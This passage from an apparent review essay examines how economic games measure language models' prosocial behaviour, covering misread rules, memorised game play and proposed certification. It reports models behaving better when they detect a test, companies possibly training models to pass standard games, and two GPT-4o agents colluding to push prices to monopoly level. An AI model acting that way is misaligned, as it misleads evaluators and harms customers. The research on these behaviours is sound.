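The payment rule is included mainly to allow comparison with human studies, since nobody can pay a model. Removing it made little difference to consistency, but raising the promised stakes made Qwen less consistent.

If everyone followed these recommendations, results from different laboratories would be easier to compare. But a shared format can also hide how much the results depend on it. If every study asked for a free answer, for example, nobody would notice that the results change when an agent has to pick from a menu, as it often does when using software.

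### Misread rules and familiar games

A model's score can stay the same when the game is reworded and still have little to do with concern for others. The simplest alternative explanation is that the model misunderstood the game. Researchers can check this with comprehension questions, as they do with people, but Wang and colleagues found that almost none of the 12 published experiments they reviewed had done so.

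When researchers do check whether models understand the game, results vary greatly. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), every model answered every question correctly in four quizzes on the rules, anonymity, reputations and how the experiment matched players. But Ma's check of payoff calculations eliminated almost 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's dictator-game trials.

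A model can also pass a quiz on the rules and then ignore them when it plays. A better check is to change the payoffs so that the sensible choice changes too. In one of Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games, a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. To maximise its points, a responder should then refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. The model was not responding to the payoffs, so its acceptance rate should not be read as a sign of an easy-going temperament.

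The same test can show whether a model is repeating what it has read about a famous game. When refusing earned 40 points, Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it more. Its boundary, about a third of the pot, is roughly where people start accepting offers in studies of the ordinary game. Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, put the boundary in the right place.

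Bin Tareaf also changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. Defecting could only lose points, so the model seems to have reproduced the last-round defection familiar from the ordinary game.

Researchers can also use games that don't appear in textbooks. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave Llama-3-8B six social dilemmas with random payoffs. The model usually defected in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but it always cooperated in two of the six when it gave its most probable answer. They conclude that it defected because it recognised the famous game, not because it calculated the payoffs. Recognising a game can therefore make a model look more selfish as well as kinder.

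Sample answers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* showed that models can identify a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs, so leaving out the game's name does little to disguise it. Asking models whether they recognise the game doesn't show whether they rely on what they have read about it, because a model may do so without being able to name the game, or name it without relying on that reading. When Bin Tareaf asked models this question outside the game, their answers predicted none of the behaviour.

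### Tests and approved answers

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues reported that language models can often recognize when someone is evaluating them. Economic games are probably among the easier tests to recognize, because users rarely tell a chatbot that it is Player A and has 100 points. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about Polachek's ultimatum game, for example, included the possibility that the game might be a test.

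Comprehension questions can make this problem worse, because a quiz about the rules is another sign of an experiment. The best check is to give the same model the same choice, with the same payoffs, both as an abstract game and as a task that looks like ordinary work. This would show how much the test setting affects the model's choice, but such comparisons are rare. Cassel's team used two work-like tasks, a purchasing desk and a computing queue, but didn't run matching abstract games.

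A model may also give the approved answer whether or not it suspects a test. Einwiller and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for all the even splits. Neutral action names remove one hint about which answer people approve of. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* goes further and presents the prisoner's dilemma as an investment game. If both players choose project green, each earns 5 points, and if both choose project blue, each earns 3. If they choose differently, the player who chose blue earns 7 and the player who chose green earns 2. Green is the cooperative choice, but its name doesn't indicate this.

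Changing the consequences gives a stronger test. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) varies the risk in a game where a group contributes to avoid a shared loss. It also checks whether agents avoid actions that are worse than another action whatever the other players do. An agent that contributes the same amount whether the loss is unlikely or almost certain may be following a rule that contributing is good, without considering what the contribution achieves.

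GPT-4o was similarly rigid in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), by Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen. It played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later paper by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes GPT-4o's choices as strikingly insensitive to those payoffs and calls such models "nice but naïve".

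### What games predict about people

Economists have argued for decades about the *external validity* of their games, or how well results carry over to life outside the laboratory. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in several games with the same people's social behaviour in the field and in the past. They found that the games predicted both poorly.

Measurement error may explain some of this. A single choice in a game is a noisy measure of a person's character, and so is a single donation. If both measures are imperfect, the correlation we observe is lower than the true one:

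observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the observed correlation is only 0.19, and the game accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in field behaviour. Combining several games should raise the observed correlation, which may be one reason studies of the cooperative phenotype have found links to behaviour outside the laboratory.

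Researchers can easily repeat a game with a language model hundreds of times, but repeating one prompt only averages out the randomness in the answers to that prompt. Gemini's "BTC" result would have persisted however many times they repeated the prompt. To measure how a model behaves more generally, researchers have to average over many wordings.

It is also hard to decide what a game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals. Of these, 34 mentioned real settings where the games should apply. They named 46 settings in total, including charity, health care, military action and splitting a restaurant bill. One paper linked the trust game to the choice of tattoos and piercings.

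With so many candidates, economists can explain almost any result afterwards, either by saying the game was never meant to predict a behaviour when it fails to, or by finding an analogy when it succeeds. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore combined their review with a wider literature search and a survey of experimental economists to list the settings that specialists expect each game to predict. Researchers who test language models could likewise say in advance which agent behaviour a high give share should predict.

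### Do models play like people?

The human evidence may not be even a rough guide to what models' scores predict, because models seem to play these games differently from people. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviews 15 studies that he presents as comparisons between models and people, and finds that the two reliably differ. By his account, models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to a Nash equilibrium than people, and the direction of the difference is strikingly consistent.

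The consistency is weaker than it sounds. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium play means defecting, so a model that cooperates more than people do and one that plays closer to equilibrium differ from people in opposite directions. Teo's table also lists two of the 15 studies as having no human participants or comparison data. He worked mostly from abstracts and could rarely tell how large a difference was. The clearest figures come from a 2023 study of a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people.

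Teo explains the differences by proposing that

human choice = game-theoretic solution + *δ*, and model's choice = game-theoretic solution,

where *δ* is the effect of people's limited ability to calculate. Models don't need to calculate, he argues, because they have read the solutions to famous games. But if the solution is the selfish one, as it usually is in textbooks, a dictator should give nothing, while the models in his review gave more than people did. The explanation may suit guessing games better than games about sharing.

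Bin Tareaf's results suggest that even a close match with human behaviour can be misleading if a study measures only one round. In the first round of a public goods game, 8 of the 11 models with enough data contributed about as much as people, roughly half of what they had. By the tenth round, people's contributions typically fall to about 15 per cent. None of the models matched that, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

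### From game scores to agents' work

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) is the most direct attempt to connect games with agents' work. It measures the behaviour of 41 open-weight models in six games and reports that these measures predict how well teams of agents do on scientific tasks. The games typically ran 67 times faster than the tasks and used 38 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Developers could therefore use the games to screen models quickly and with little computation.

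However, team success is a weak test of prosocial behaviour. A capable model may do well in both the games and the science because it understands instructions, so it is more useful to compare models of similar general ability. Members of a scientific team also share a goal, so their success is little evidence of what an agent would do if it could gain at another's expense, or of how it would treat people outside the team.

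There is very little other evidence that a model's game scores predict its conduct in longer tasks. However, Lu and colleagues found that training a model on games can affect its behaviour elsewhere. They fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of GPT-4o on a few hundred examples of how a particular kind of player would choose. For one version, the player cared only about its own payoff. For the other, the player also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea the researchers associate with the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

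The Kantian version's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Its accuracy on one part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, but it made things up as often as before. These results show that game-based training can change behaviour outside the games, but not that a higher game score predicts better behaviour among models without such training.

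### The dispute over standard games

Critics argue that more prisoner's dilemma studies would add little to what we know about advanced agents. The games are too simple to resemble real conflicts, but richer simulations make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general ability. Many models also pursue goals poorly. If a model cooperates because it fails to identify the gain from defecting, its cooperation could reassure researchers even though a more capable successor might identify that gain and defect.

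These critics would rather study narrower properties, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment that has come to work against its interests, whether it will accept a loss to make others worse off, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would measure each property in many different tasks and separately study how it affects groups of agents. They would then use simulated dilemmas to test predictions instead of to produce the score.

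Chen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and propose testing agents in economic games before companies deploy them. An evaluator would choose games that suit the intended use, estimate the model's preferences from its choices, and then check the estimates in simulations of the real setting. Companies whose models pass could receive some legal protection if the model later causes harm, or insurers could demand the tests. A certificate would cover a particular model with its system prompt, tools and field of use, and would lapse if any of them changed. The Passau results on system prompts support that condition.

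They see the advantage of games as making a model's values explicit enough to compare and debate. They estimate GPT-4o's weight for being ahead at 0.67, against 0.24 for people, and its weight for being behind at 0.18, against 0.16. But such weights can predict behaviour under new payoffs only if the model responds to payoffs, and they report that GPT-4o barely did, so its 0.67 may do little more than summarise how it habitually plays.

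They also consider whether a company could train a model to recognise the standard games and play them fairly. They answer that evaluators can draw on an enormous number of payoffs and stories, and that playing fair regardless of the payoffs would reveal such training. This would catch a crude trick, but not a model that recognises the whole family of tests and responds sensibly to the payoffs in each.

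Their pricing simulation is the best argument for including the real setting in the test. Two copies of an agent repeatedly set prices as competitors, with instructions not to undermine profits. The standard GPT-4o, which had been highly cooperative in the games, also cooperated with its rival, and prices drifted up to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. The version trained to be selfish settled at the monopoly price, while the Kantian version resisted stable collusion. A regulator who looked only at the cooperation rate would have approved the standard model, even though its cooperation raised prices for customers.
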